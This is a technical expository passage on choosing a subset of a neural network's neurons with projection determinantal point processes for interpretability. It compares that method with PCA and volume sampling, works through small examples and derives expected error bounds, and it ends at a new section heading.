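# Selecting neurons with determinantal point processes: error guarantees and use for interpretability

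## Choosing original neurons instead of principal components

A projection determinantal point process (DPP) randomly picks a fixed number of columns from a table of numbers, so that the picked columns differ from one another and together nearly reproduce the whole table. When the table records the internal state of a neural network, each column corresponds to a neuron, and the DPP gives a short list of neurons for a person to study. This use would belong to interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute and how. The classical way to condense such a table is principal component analysis (PCA), which returns mixtures of all the neurons. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) mention an early case from 1991, when Elman applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it processed sentences word by word.

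### Neurons and the activation matrix

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. In a typical hidden layer, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Language models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so each neuron has one activation per token. Most language models are transformers, in which attention blocks carry information between tokens and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks process each token separately. In a transformer, "neuron" usually means a unit in the hidden layer of an MLP block, before the block's last matrix mixes the units together. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of units that reproduce a language model's behaviour. The sets were about a hundred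 times smaller when they used the hidden activations instead of the mixed outputs.

The activation matrix X records the activations of d neurons on N inputs or tokens, with one row per input or token and one column per neuron. Such matrices have more rows than columns. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) recorded activations at one million token positions at each layer of three language models. Their columns are coordinates of the residual stream, the running total to which every block adds its output, rather than MLP neurons, but the matrix has the same form.

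To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher can pull out the rows with the highest values in its column and look for what they have in common. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a project in which GPT-4 wrote explanations for neurons of the smaller GPT-2, such as "this neuron activates for military related words". Llama 3.1 8B, the open model in the main experiments of Arora and colleagues, has more than 450,000 MLP neurons, too many to check this way by hand.

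A short list of neurons would at least tell the researcher where to begin. In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) want such a list because a reduced network takes less computation to run, and because the choice may reveal whether individual neurons have identifiable roles. Useful short lists exist for narrow tasks. With about 200 neurons, Arora and colleagues could reproduce almost perfectly the model's preference for a singular or a plural verb after a given subject. However, they ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on that preference. A selection made from X alone uses no information about the task, and whether it would find the same neurons is an open question.

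### Singular values and the error of PCA

In PCA, a direction is a list of d weights, one per neuron, whose squares add up to one. These weights give a weighted sum of the activations in each row of X. The first principal direction, v₁, maximises the total of the squared weighted sums over all rows, and the square root of that total is the first singular value, σ₁. Each later direction maximises the same quantity among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones, which gives σ₂ to σᵣ, where r is the rank of X. In matrix notation, X = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the directions (the right singular vectors), Σ holds the singular values in decreasing order, and each column of U holds the weighted sums for one direction, rescaled to length one. The first k columns of V form the matrix Vₖ.

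All the squared singular values together equal the sum of squared entries of X. If one keeps only k directions, the closest table they can produce differs from X by an approximation error of

E_PCA(k) = σₖ₊₁² + σₖ₊₂² + … + σᵣ².

Dividing the error by the sum of squared entries of X gives the unexplained fraction. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, analyze nine measurements on each of 88 fossil teeth. The first two components account for 78.8% and 16.7% of the variation, so with k = 2 the unexplained fraction is 0.045. They first subtract each column's mean, as is standard, so that the squares measure variation around the mean. The algebra is the same without this step, but the error then also depends on how well the k directions capture the means.

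Activations can look even more compressible. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in Pythia-160M, a small language model, a single component explains 93% of the variance at layer 4, compared with 5% at the embedding, where the tokens enter. In untrained copies of the model, the first component explains about 4% at layer 4. A figure such as 93% can be misleading because raw transformer activations contain rare, extremely large values. The error is a sum of squares, so a few huge entries can make up most of the total. A selection could then leave only a tiny fraction of that total unexplained while reproducing ordinary activations badly. Liu and Han limit the effect of these large values by scaling every row to length one.

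### Column subset selection

Column subset selection replaces the k free directions with k of the original columns. Let S be the set of chosen column numbers and C the N × k table made of those columns. Every other neuron's column has a best least-squares approximation as a linear combination of the columns of C. Geometrically, this is its projection onto their span, the set of all such combinations. The approximation error of the choice is

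E(S) = min over B of ‖X − CB‖² = ‖X − CC⁺X‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, B is a k × d table of coefficients and C⁺ is the pseudoinverse of C, the matrix that solves the least-squares problem. The task is to find the S with the smallest E(S). Sood and Hastie (2023), in *A Statistical View of Column Subset Selection*, show that it is the same task as finding the "principal variables" that McCabe proposed to statisticians in 1984. Their proof also shows that E(S) depends on X only through the d × d matrix XᵀX. For a language model this is a real convenience, since one can add up XᵀX batch by batch and never store the million rows.

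PCA is the natural baseline for any such choice, because no subset of k columns can have a smaller error. The reconstruction CC⁺X has rank at most k, and PCA gives the closest table to X among those of rank at most k. The error ratio, E(S) / E_PCA(k), is therefore at least 1, and it measures how many times larger the error is with original neurons than with principal components.

The ratio of the selected neurons' error to PCA's error can mislead on its own. Suppose two neurons have columns of length one with inner product 0.6, and k = 1. PCA weights both equally and leaves an error of 0.4, while keeping either neuron leaves 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, a ratio of 1.6. If the neurons are nearly identical, with inner product 0.99, PCA leaves 0.01 and a single neuron leaves 0.0199. The ratio rises to 1.99, even though the kept neuron misses only about 1% of the sum of squares. A high ratio may therefore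 not matter when PCA's error is close to zero, and a ratio near 1 still means a large error when PCA does badly.

### Why the components are hard to name

Principal directions are sometimes easy to understand, and then accepting the larger error that comes with choosing neurons is pointless. In the fossil teeth example, all the weights of the first component have the same sign, so it measures overall size, and the second contrasts length with height and width. Jolliffe and Cadima add that interpretation becomes difficult with more variables, because many of them have weights too large to ignore. A direction in a hidden layer may have thousands of such weights.

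A principal component can also combine properties that a person would keep separate. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) examines a network trained on particle detector data. The network's tenth principal component combines clean activity and auxiliary activity, while another method found separate units for these two properties.

*RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives a different reason. PCA uses no labels, so it is not easy to tell what each component encodes. This is true, but it applies equally to neurons chosen from X without labels. A neuron's advantage is that it is already part of the network. A researcher can inspect its incoming and outgoing weights, switch it off without touching any other neuron in the layer, and find the same neuron again when the data change.

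Keeping original columns helps interpretation less with neurons than in ordinary statistics. Belhadji, Bardenet and Chainais (2018), who proposed the method in *A determinantal point process for column subset selection*, argue that original features generally have a direct interpretation, which selection preserves. This is true of a table whose columns are ages and incomes, but the columns of an activation matrix have no such labels. Selection preserves only the meaning a neuron already has, and *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) notes that neurons usually fire in diverse and seemingly unrelated contexts.

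### Why nobody can try every subset

Finding the best subset by computing E(S) for every one is impractical in a large layer. With d = 4,096 neurons and k = 50, there are about 10¹¹⁶ subsets, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need more than 10⁹⁹ years. If each check takes a lot of computation, exhaustive search becomes impractical in far smaller layers. Mele and colleagues, who score subsets by how well the kept neurons distinguish the network's states rather than by E(S), searched exhaustively in a layer of 10 neurons but used a randomised search in a layer of 25.

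A fast exact method that works for every matrix is unlikely to exist. Shitov (2017), in *Column Subset Selection Is NP-Complete*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves any NP-complete problem in polynomial time. The proof uses the problem of colouring a graph with three colours so that neighbouring vertices differ. Given a graph with n vertices, Shitov builds a matrix with three columns for each vertex, one per colour, and one column for each edge. A choice of n columns can bring the error below a certain threshold only if it contains exactly one colour column per vertex and gives neighbouring vertices different colours. A fast exact method for choosing columns would therefore also quickly decide whether any given graph has a three-colouring, which is a famously hard problem.

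In their overview *Many (most?) column subset selection criteria are NP hard*, Ipsen and Saibaba (2025) report that no efficient algorithm can even come arbitrarily close to the optimum if the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved assumption of complexity theory, is true. They show that most other criteria for picking representative columns are hard too. One exception is minimizing the total sum of squares of the chosen columns, which only requires taking the shortest ones, but these belong to the least active neurons, which summarize a layer poorly.

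These are worst-case results, and a particular activation matrix may be much easier to handle. Still, a practical method has to accept a good subset without knowing whether it is the best. One option is to draw the subset at random from a distribution that favours subsets with small errors. The projection DPP does this by giving each subset a probability equal to a squared determinant built from Vₖ, and Belhadji and colleagues bound its expected error relative to that of PCA.

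### Four tests for a selection

Whether such a draw gives a good short list of neurons comes down to four questions:

- Is the approximation error low, both relative to PCA and as a fraction of the whole?
- Is it low on every draw? A bound on the average leaves room for an unlucky subset, and a researcher may draw only once.
- Can a person understand the chosen units?
- Do those units carry the model's behaviour?

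The two questions about error are linear algebra questions and can be answered from the matrix X alone. However low E(S) is, it cannot answer the questions about understanding and behaviour, which concern the model, because X does not include what the inputs meant to a human reader or the weights that connect the neurons to the output. Depending on those weights, a neuron with small activations may matter a great deal later in the model.

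Researchers get evidence about the model from other tools, such as linear probes. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on activations to predict a label, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the probe may combine all of them to predict the label. In the neutrino network, a probe on all 256 dimensions predicted one kind of reconstruction error well (0.925 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but none of the individual units that the researchers extracted passed their test for it.

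Ablation tests what the model actually uses. The researcher replaces a unit's activation with zero, or with its mean over many inputs, and observes how the output changes. To judge a chosen set, one ablates everything outside it. Arora and colleagues define the faithfulness of the set as

(m(set) − m(none)) / (m(full) − m(none)),

where m is a measure of the behaviour, for instance the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is" after "The parents". The three terms are its average with only the set intact, with every unit ablated, and in the untouched model. A value of 1 means that the chosen units reproduce the behaviour in full.

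The main alternative to choosing neurons is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few active units, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the usual form, in which an encoder turns a vector of D activations into K latents, with K much larger than D, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many latents at once. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), latents scored as more interpretable than both principal components and the model's original coordinates, so the units returned by a method that selects original neurons may be less interpretable than latents. But SAEs can require a lot of storage and computing power. Liu and Han cite Gemma Scope,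 a public collection of SAEs that took about 20 pebibytes of saved activations and over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

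## How a projection determinantal point process selects a subset

A DPP on d neurons is a random subset S whose probabilities come from a single symmetric d × d matrix K, called the kernel. For every fixed set A of neurons,

P(A ⊆ S) = det(K_A),

where K_A keeps only the rows and columns of K that belong to A. The left side is an inclusion probability, the chance that S contains all of A, whatever else it contains. For a single neuron i the determinant is just the diagonal entry, so P(i ∈ S) = Kᵢᵢ.

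Macchi first studied these processes in 1975 as a model of fermions, particles such as electrons that cannot share a quantum state. The same formula also describes the eigenvalues of certain random matrices and the edges of a random spanning tree (Hough, Krishnapur and colleagues, 2006, *Determinantal Processes and Independence*). Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Determinantal Point Processes for Machine Learning*, used DPPs to choose search results that cover several aspects of a query instead of repeating the most popular one.

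### Repulsion between pairs

For two neurons i and j, the definition gives a 2 × 2 determinant:

P(i ∈ S and j ∈ S) = KᵢᵢKⱼⱼ − Kᵢⱼ².

If i and j were included independently, both would be in S with probability P(i ∈ S) P(j ∈ S) = KᵢᵢKⱼⱼ. The DPP subtracts Kᵢⱼ² from this product. This effect, called repulsion, means that no pair appears together more often than under independence, and a pair with a large Kᵢⱼ appears together much less often.

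A symmetric matrix K defines a DPP exactly when all its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1. A matrix with Kᵢᵢ = Kⱼⱼ = 0.5 and Kᵢⱼ = 0.6 fails this condition, and the probability of selecting both i and j would be 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11. *Negative Dependence as a toolbox for machine learning* (Tran, Petrovic and colleagues, 2025) calls the eigenvalue condition the Macchi–Soshnikov theorem.

The eigenvalues also determine how the size of S is distributed. The size has the same distribution as the number of heads in independent coin tosses, one per eigenvalue, where the eigenvalue is the chance of heads, so it generally varies from draw to draw. S is certain to contain exactly k neurons only when k eigenvalues are 1 and the rest are 0. A symmetric matrix with these eigenvalues is an orthogonal projection onto a k-dimensional subspace, and the process is then a projection DPP.

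### The kernel and the leverage scores

Belhadji and colleagues project onto the principal subspace, the one spanned by the first k principal directions of X. Their kernel is

K = VₖVₖᵀ.

Let wᵢ be row i of Vₖ. It holds the k weights of neuron i in the first k principal directions, and each kernel entry is an inner product of two such rows, Kᵢⱼ = wᵢ · wⱼ. On the diagonal this gives the leverage score of neuron i,

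ℓᵢ = Kᵢᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖²,

which is also the probability that the DPP picks that neuron. Adding the scores of all d neurons means adding all the squared entries of Vₖ. Each of its k columns has length one, so the scores sum to k. With d = 4,096 and k = 50, the average score is about 0.012.

The pair formula becomes ℓᵢℓⱼ sin²φ, where φ is the angle between wᵢ and wⱼ. Two neurons with leverage scores of 0.5 appear together with probability 0.25 when their rows are at right angles, 0.0625 when the angle is 30 degrees, and 0 when the rows are parallel.

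The DPP's repulsion depends on the similarity between rows of Vₖ, which can differ greatly from the similarity between activations. Barthelmé, Tremblay and Amblard (2022) note in *A Faster Sampler for Discrete Determinantal Point Processes* that any orthonormal basis of the subspace gives the same K. The singular values therefore help decide which k directions are included, but have no further effect. Suppose a matrix of rank 2 has σ₁ = 10 and σ₂ = 1, and two neurons have rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Their activation columns are 5u₁ + 0.5u₂ and 5u₁ − 0.5u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the first two columns of U, and the cosine between the activation columns is 0.98. With k = 2, however, their rows are orthogonal, so the DPP does not repel them at all. This makes sense for reconstruction, because u₂ can be recovered from the small difference between the two activation columns. It is less useful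 for a person who wants a varied list, since two of the selected neurons may fire on nearly the same inputs.

### The angle between the chosen neurons and the principal subspace

The leverage scores also have a geometric meaning. Imagine a space with one axis per neuron, in which every row of X is a point. The principal subspace is a k-dimensional plane through the origin. If one projects the unit vector along neuron i's axis onto this plane, the squared length of the projection is ℓᵢ. Hence

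ℓᵢ = cos²θᵢ,

where θᵢ is the angle between the axis and the plane. A score of 1 means that the axis lies in the plane, and a score of 0 means that it is perpendicular to it.

A similar formula holds for a whole subset. Since S always has k members, it can contain a given set A of k neurons only by being equal to A. The probability of that set is therefore

P(S = A) = det(K_A) = det(V_A)²,

where V_A is the k × k matrix made of the rows of Vₖ for the neurons in A. The axes of these neurons span a k-dimensional subspace of their own, and its position relative to the principal subspace is described by k principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one available among directions at right angles to those already used. As Belhadji and colleagues show, det(V_A)² is the product of the squared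 cosines of these k angles. A subset is likely when all the angles are small, and a single right angle makes it impossible.

Considering whole subsets matters when neurons duplicate one another. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 have identical columns in X, and each is fairly well aligned with the principal subspace. The span of their two axes contains the direction "neuron 1 minus neuron 2". The activations never vary along that direction, so it is perpendicular to the principal subspace. One of the principal angles is therefore 90 degrees, and the DPP cannot pick both neurons, however high their individual scores.

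### Drawing a sample

Hough and colleagues gave a sampler that avoids computing the determinant of every subset. It picks the neurons one at a time and still produces exactly the right distribution. For this kernel it works as follows:

1. Compute the first k right singular vectors of X with a truncated singular value decomposition, which stops after k singular values, and place them in the columns of Vₖ.
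2. Pick one neuron at random, with probability equal to the squared length of its row divided by k.
3. Project the picked row out of all the rows. If neuron i was picked, replace every wⱼ by wⱼ − (wⱼ · wᵢ / ‖wᵢ‖²) wᵢ.
4. Pick the next neuron in the same way from the shortened rows, dividing by k − 1 this time, then k − 2 and so on, until there are k neurons.

The divisors fall by one because each projection reduces the rows' total squared length by exactly 1. The columns of Vₖ are orthonormal, so the rows have a total squared length of 1 along any single direction. The picked row becomes zero, so the sampler cannot pick the same neuron twice. Any rows parallel to it also become zero, and nearly parallel rows become very short.

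The case k = 2 shows why the resulting probabilities are correct. The sampler picks j first with probability Kⱼⱼ/2. After the projection, the squared length of row i is Kᵢᵢ − Kᵢⱼ²/Kⱼⱼ, and the divisor is now 1, so the order "j, then i" has probability (KᵢᵢKⱼⱼ − Kᵢⱼ²)/2. The opposite order has the same probability, and the two probabilities sum to the determinant in the pair formula. For larger k, Hough and colleagues use the rule that volume is base times height. The lengths of the picked rows, each measured just before its pick, are the successive heights of the solid that the original rows span, so their product is its volume, |det(V_A)|. Each order therefore has probability det(V_A)²/k!, and the probabilities of the k! orders sum to det(V_A)².

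In *Adaptive Randomized Pivoting for Column Subset Selection, DEIM, and Low-Rank Approximation*, Cortinovis and Kressner (2024) arrive at the same procedure from numerical linear algebra and remark that it is equivalent to a DPP. They compute the projections with Householder reflections, a standard way to limit rounding errors.

Each projection updates d rows of k numbers, so k picks take on the order of dk² operations once the decomposition is available. With d = 4,096 and k = 50, that is about ten million. Forming XᵀX from a million rows alone takes about 17 trillion multiplications, so nearly all the computation goes into preparing the decomposition. Further draws reuse the same Vₖ, so each adds only about ten million operations.

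Barthelmé and colleagues reduce the computation further by not updating every row. Their sampler proposes a neuron with probability proportional to its original leverage score, then accepts it with probability equal to its remaining squared length divided by its original squared length. It only has to compare the proposed row with the earlier picks. The expected number of operations is of order dk + k³ log k for the first sample and k³ log k for each further one. On a 2017 laptop, the standard sampler was faster for small collections, but the new one was faster above about 1,000 items. Epperly (2025), in *Adaptive randomized pivoting and volume sampling*, speeds up the same idea by testing proposals in blocks, which suits modern hardware better.

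### Volume sampling

The projection DPP is closely related to an older method. In 2006 Deshpande, Rademacher, Vempala and Wang proposed volume sampling, which picks a set A of k columns with probability

P(S = A) ∝ det(X_AᵀX_A),

where X_A contains the columns of X that belong to A. This determinant is the squared volume of the solid spanned by the chosen columns, so for two columns it is the squared area of a parallelogram. A set gets a high probability if its columns are long and point in different directions. According to *Make the most of what you have* (2025), Kulesza and Taskar's k-DPP, a distribution over subsets of fixed size k, is equivalent to volume sampling, which had appeared five years earlier.

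Volume sampling can proceed in two random steps. The first picks a set M of k of the r right singular vectors, with probability proportional to the product of σₘ² over m in M. The second draws a sample from the projection DPP whose kernel projects onto the span of those k vectors. Volume sampling is therefore a mixture of projection DPPs, one for each possible M. The component with the greatest weight uses the vectors with the k largest singular values, and its kernel is VₖVₖᵀ. Belhadji and colleagues always use this component, so their method is volume sampling without the first random step.

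*Incremental Column Subset Selection via Conditional Determinantal Point Processes* (Grigori and Xue, 2026) describes the projection DPP as equivalent to volume sampling applied to the rank-k table that PCA produces. In that table, the squared volume of a set A equals det(V_A)² times σ₁²σ₂²…σₖ². The second factor is the same for every set, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one.

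Volume sampling on the full matrix sometimes uses a pick on a direction that PCA would discard. How often this happens depends on the singular values. The top component has almost all the weight if σₖ₊₁ is far below σₖ, but it may have very little if the singular values fall slowly, even though no other component has more. The DPP is still not better on every matrix, and volume sampling has the stronger worst-case guarantee.

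### An example with four neurons

Suppose we want to choose k = 2 of four neurons. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be orthonormal vectors with one entry per input. In the matrix X, neurons 1 and 2 both have the column 3u₁, neuron 3 has 2u₂ and neuron 4 has 0.5u₃. The squared entries of X sum to 9 + 9 + 4 + 0.25 = 22.25.

The first principal direction gives neurons 1 and 2 a weight of 1/√2 each. The weighted sum of their columns is 3√2 u₁, so σ₁² = 18. The second direction is neuron 3 alone, with σ₂² = 4, and the third is neuron 4 alone, with σ₃² = 0.25. PCA with two components therefore leaves an error of 0.25.

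The rows of V₂ are (1/√2, 0) for neurons 1 and 2, (0, 1) for neuron 3 and (0, 0) for neuron 4. The leverage scores are 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 0, which add up to 2. Neuron 3 has smaller activations than neurons 1 and 2, but it is certain to be picked because no other neuron's activations have a component along u₂.

The off-diagonal entry K₁₂ is 1/2, so neurons 1 and 2 appear together with probability 1/2 × 1/2 − (1/2)² = 0. For neuron 3 paired with either neuron 1 or neuron 2, the off-diagonal entry is 0, so the probability is 1/2 × 1 − 0 = 1/2. Sampling one neuron at a time gives the same result. If the sampler picks neuron 1 first, rows 1 and 2 become zero, and only neuron 3 remains. If it picks neuron 3 first, rows 1 and 2 keep their lengths, and it chooses between them with equal probability. Either possible pair reproduces u₁ and u₂ exactly and misses only neuron 4, so the error is always 0.25,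 the same as with PCA.

Two independent draws with probabilities proportional to the leverage scores do much worse. On each draw, neurons 1 and 2 have probability 1/4 each and neuron 3 has 1/2. With probability 1/4, both draws fall on neurons 1 and 2, which leaves out u₂ and gives an error of 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. With probability 1/4, both fall on neuron 3, which leaves out u₁ and gives 18 + 0.25 = 18.25. Only in the remaining half of the cases is the error 0.25. The average is

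¼ × 4.25 + ¼ × 18.25 + ½ × 0.25 = 5.75.

Grigori and Xue point out that sampling by leverage scores keeps the DPP's individual inclusion probabilities but loses the dependence between picks. *Make the most of what you have* gives an example that is hard for independent draws from any distribution, so choosing better probabilities does not solve the problem in general.

Volume sampling picks a pair with probability proportional to the squared area its columns span. The columns of each pair here are either parallel or at right angles, so the squared area is either 0 or the product of the squared lengths. It is 0 for neurons 1 and 2, 9 × 4 = 36 for each pair that joins neuron 3 to neuron 1 or 2, 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 for each pair that joins neuron 4 to neuron 1 or 2, and 4 × 0.25 = 1 for neurons 3 and 4. The squared areas of all six pairs add up to 77.5. The table gives the probabilities under all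 three methods.

| Neurons picked | Error | Projection DPP | Two independent draws | Volume sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.25 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 36/77.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.25 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 36/77.5 |
| Only 1, only 2, or 1 and 2 | 4.25 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Only 3 | 18.25 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.25/77.5 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.25/77.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 1/77.5 |
| Average error | | 0.25 | 5.75 | 0.70 |

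The average error of volume sampling is (72 × 0.25 + 4.5 × 4 + 1 × 18)/77.5 = 54/77.5, or about 0.70. Its top component has weight σ₁²σ₂² = 72 out of 77.5, about 93%. In the other 7% of draws, it picks neuron 4 and the error is larger. The DPP leaves 1.1% of the sum of squares unexplained, compared with 3.1% for volume sampling and 26% for independent draws.

The DPP matches PCA in this unusually simple example because neurons 1 and 2 are exact copies and neuron 4 has a leverage score of exactly zero. If the copies were imperfect, keeping only one would lose part of the other, and the error would be higher than PCA's.

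### Different neurons for the same content

In the example, two people who each draw one subset will get different subsets half the time, one with neurons 1 and 3 and the other with neurons 2 and 3. The two subsets summarize X equally well, but neurons 1 and 2 may have different outgoing weights and so affect the rest of the network differently.

The disagreement can be much greater in a larger layer. Suppose that 200 neurons form 50 groups of four exact copies, that the 50 activation patterns are linearly independent, and that k = 50. The projection DPP then picks one neuron at random from each group. This is stratified sampling, which Barthelmé and colleagues describe as a special case of projection DPPs. Every list it produces has zero error, whereas choosing neurons independently would take about 225 picks on average to reach every group. But there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, equally likely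 lists, and two of them share only 12.5 neurons on average. A neuron's absence from one list is therefore weak evidence that it carries nothing important.

The kernel shows which neurons could have replaced a selected neuron. If neither score is zero and Kᵢⱼ² equals KᵢᵢKⱼⱼ, rows i and j of Vₖ are parallel, and the two neurons' activations are proportional within the principal subspace. In the four-neuron example, K₁₂² and K₁₁K₂₂ are both 1/4, so neuron 2 is a substitute for neuron 1. A researcher could publish such substitutes next to each selected neuron so that readers know a different draw might have selected another neuron for the same content.

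## What has been proved about the error compared with PCA

Two draws from the projection DPP can select almost entirely different neurons, so the theorems bound the average of E(S) over all draws, as a multiple of PCA's error E_PCA(k). If the multiple is 3, the error ratio is at most 3 on average.

### Volume sampling and the factor k + 1

The oldest of these bounds is the one that Deshpande and colleagues proved for volume sampling in 2006: its expected error is at most k + 1 times PCA's. Adding a column j to a set S multiplies the squared volume of the set by the squared distance from column j to the span of S, and E(S) is the sum of these squared distances over all j. The squared volume of S times E(S) is therefore the total squared volume of all sets of k + 1 columns that contain S. When one adds this up over every S, each set of k + 1 columns appears k + 1 times, once for each column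 that could have joined last. Let eₘ be the total squared volume of all sets of m columns. It depends only on the singular values, because it equals the sum of the products of all sets of m different squared singular values. Then

average of E(S) = (k + 1) eₖ₊₁ / eₖ.

For the four neurons in the earlier example, this is 3 × 18/77.5, or 0.70. Guruswami and Sinop (2011), in *Optimal Column-Based Low-Rank Matrix Reconstruction*, note that the formula is already in the 2006 paper. The bound follows from the formula because every product in eₖ₊₁ contains at least one σₘ² with m > k. Removing the factor with the highest index leaves a product from eₖ. Hence eₖ₊₁ is at most eₖ times σₖ₊₁² + … + σᵣ², and that sum is E_PCA(k).

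No method that keeps k original columns can guarantee a smaller factor than k + 1 for every matrix. Grigori and Xue show this with k + 1 neurons whose columns have equal lengths and equal angles to one another. Apart from a small component of ε/√(k + 1) along one extra direction, the columns lie in a k-dimensional space and sum to zero there. PCA drops the extra direction and leaves an error of ε². A selection of k neurons must rebuild the missing one as roughly minus the sum of the others, so the small components of all k + 1 neurons add up to √(k + 1) ε in its error, which is (k + 1)ε² after squaring. With the best least-squares coefficients, the ratio to PCA's error is (k + 1)/(1 + kε²), whichever neuron is missing, and it approaches k + 1 as ε shrinks. The pair of nearly identical neurons with an error ratio of 1.99 was the case k = 1.

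### The first bounds for the projection DPP

In the 2020 journal version of their paper, Belhadji and colleagues first prove that, for any X, the expected error of the projection DPP is at most k(d + 1 − k) times PCA's (Proposition 17). With k = 50 and d = 4,096, this factor is 202,350, compared with 51 for volume sampling.

Their Proposition 18 is sharper when the matrix has a favourable structure. It uses two quantities. The first, p, is the number of neurons whose leverage score is not zero. The second, β, measures how flat the spectrum is beyond the cut. It is σₖ₊₁² divided by the average of the d − k squared singular values that PCA discards, so it equals 1 when they are all the same and d − k when only one of them is nonzero. The factor becomes

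1 + βk(p − k)/(d − k).

Substituting the definition of β shows that the average of E(S) is at most E_PCA(k) + k(p − k)σₖ₊₁². With k = 50, d = 4,096 and p = 500, the factor is 6.6 for β = 1, much lower than 51. But β is rarely close to 1 when the singular values decay. If their squares fall as 1/i², β is about 80 and the factor is over 440.

The other difficulty is p. A neuron that never fires has a leverage score of exactly zero, but an active neuron will usually have some weight in at least one of the top k directions, however small. Theorem 19 therefore replaces p with an effective number. Rank the neurons by leverage score and choose a number θ ≥ 1. Let p_eff be the smallest number of top neurons whose scores add up to at least k − 1 + 1/θ. Then draw from the DPP repeatedly until every selected neuron is among these top p_eff. The remaining neurons have a total score of at most 1 − 1/θ,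 which is the expected number of picks from among them. A draw therefore avoids them all with probability at least 1/θ, and with θ = 2 the procedure takes at most two draws on average. The factor for the accepted draws is

1 + β(p_eff + 1 − k)(k − 1 + θ)/(d − k).

For p_eff = 500, θ = 2 and β = 1, it is 6.7, almost the same as with exact zeros. The bound still depends on β, and Belhadji and colleagues left finding one that does not to future work.

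### A proof of the factor k + 1 for the DPP

Cortinovis and Kressner proved a bound that does not depend on β, p or d for a pivoting algorithm that draws from the same projection DPP. The factor is k + 1, the same as for volume sampling. In the example with 4,096 neurons, the factor falls from 202,350 to 51, so volume sampling had the stronger worst-case guarantee only because the earlier analysis of the DPP was loose.

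A short proof uses two standard facts about determinants. Let R = X − XVₖVₖᵀ be the part of X that PCA leaves over, so that ‖R‖² = E_PCA(k). For a subset S with det(V_S) ≠ 0, approximate X by

X_S B, where B = (V_Sᵀ)⁻¹Vₖᵀ.

These are not the best least-squares coefficients, so the resulting error is at least E(S). They do reproduce the PCA part of X exactly, because the columns of XVₖVₖᵀ that belong to S are XVₖV_Sᵀ, and multiplying them by B gives XVₖVₖᵀ back. Only R contributes to the error, which is R − R_S B. The rows of R are perpendicular to the principal subspace and the rows of R_S B lie inside it, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

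E(S) ≤ ‖R‖² + ‖R_S(V_Sᵀ)⁻¹‖².

The last term needs an average of at most k‖R‖². Take one row r of R at a time, and let r_S be its entries for the neurons in S. The row contributes the squared length of the vector z that solves V_S z = r_S. By Cramer's rule,

zᵢ = det(V_S with column i replaced by r_S) / det(V_S).

The DPP picks S with probability det(V_S)², which cancels the squared denominator. The average of zᵢ² is therefore a sum of squared numerators. Now let M be the matrix Vₖ with its column i replaced by r. The Cauchy–Binet formula states that the squared determinants of all k × k blocks of rows of M add up to det(MᵀM). The columns of M are perpendicular to one another. One has length ‖r‖ and the others have length 1, so det(MᵀM) = ‖r‖². Each of the k entries of z thus contributes at most ‖r‖² on average, and adding up the entries and the rows gives k‖R‖². Therefore

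average of E(S) ≤ (k + 1) E_PCA(k).

Cortinovis and Kressner prove it differently, one pick at a time. With k = 50, the first pick multiplies the expected error of the oblique reconstruction X_S B by at most 51/50, the second by at most 50/49, and so on until the last, which multiplies it by at most 2. The product of these factors is 51.

They state that the average error of X_S B is exactly k + 1 times PCA's, and Epperly repeats this. In general, the average is at most k + 1 times PCA's. Equality holds if det(V_S) is nonzero for every subset S, but it can fail otherwise, because the Cauchy–Binet sum includes all subsets, while the DPP never draws those with det(V_S) = 0, so their terms are missing from the average. In the four-neuron example, equality would give an average error of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, but both possible draws have an error of 0.25.

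Even where the equality holds, it applies to the error given by the coefficients in B, and the least-squares error E(S) may be far smaller. For example, if the d columns of X are perpendicular and have length 1, any k of them give a least-squares error of d − k, the same as PCA, while the coefficients in B give an error up to k + 1 times as large.

Epperly derives the same factor from a regression problem. PCA describes the activations of all d neurons on a single input with k coordinates, one for each principal direction. These coordinates can be estimated from the k selected neurons alone, by solving for the values that match their activations exactly, and then used to predict the other neurons. If the DPP made the selection, the expected squared error over all d neurons is at most k + 1 times the error of the best coordinates. The estimated coordinates are also unbiased, meaning that their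 average over draws equals the best coordinates. In the worst case, no method that reads only k of the d activations can guarantee a smaller factor.

This view also explains the size of the older bound. When the selected neurons are poorly aligned with the principal subspace, the entries of V_S⁻¹ are large, and a small residual in those neurons becomes a large error in the coordinates. Cortinovis and Kressner calculate that the squared entries of V_S⁻¹ add up to k(d − k + 1) on average, which is also the factor in Proposition 17. A bound based on this number allows for the residual to point in the most harmful direction on every draw, while the new proof averages over the residual's actual entries.

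### Approximate directions and unlucky draws

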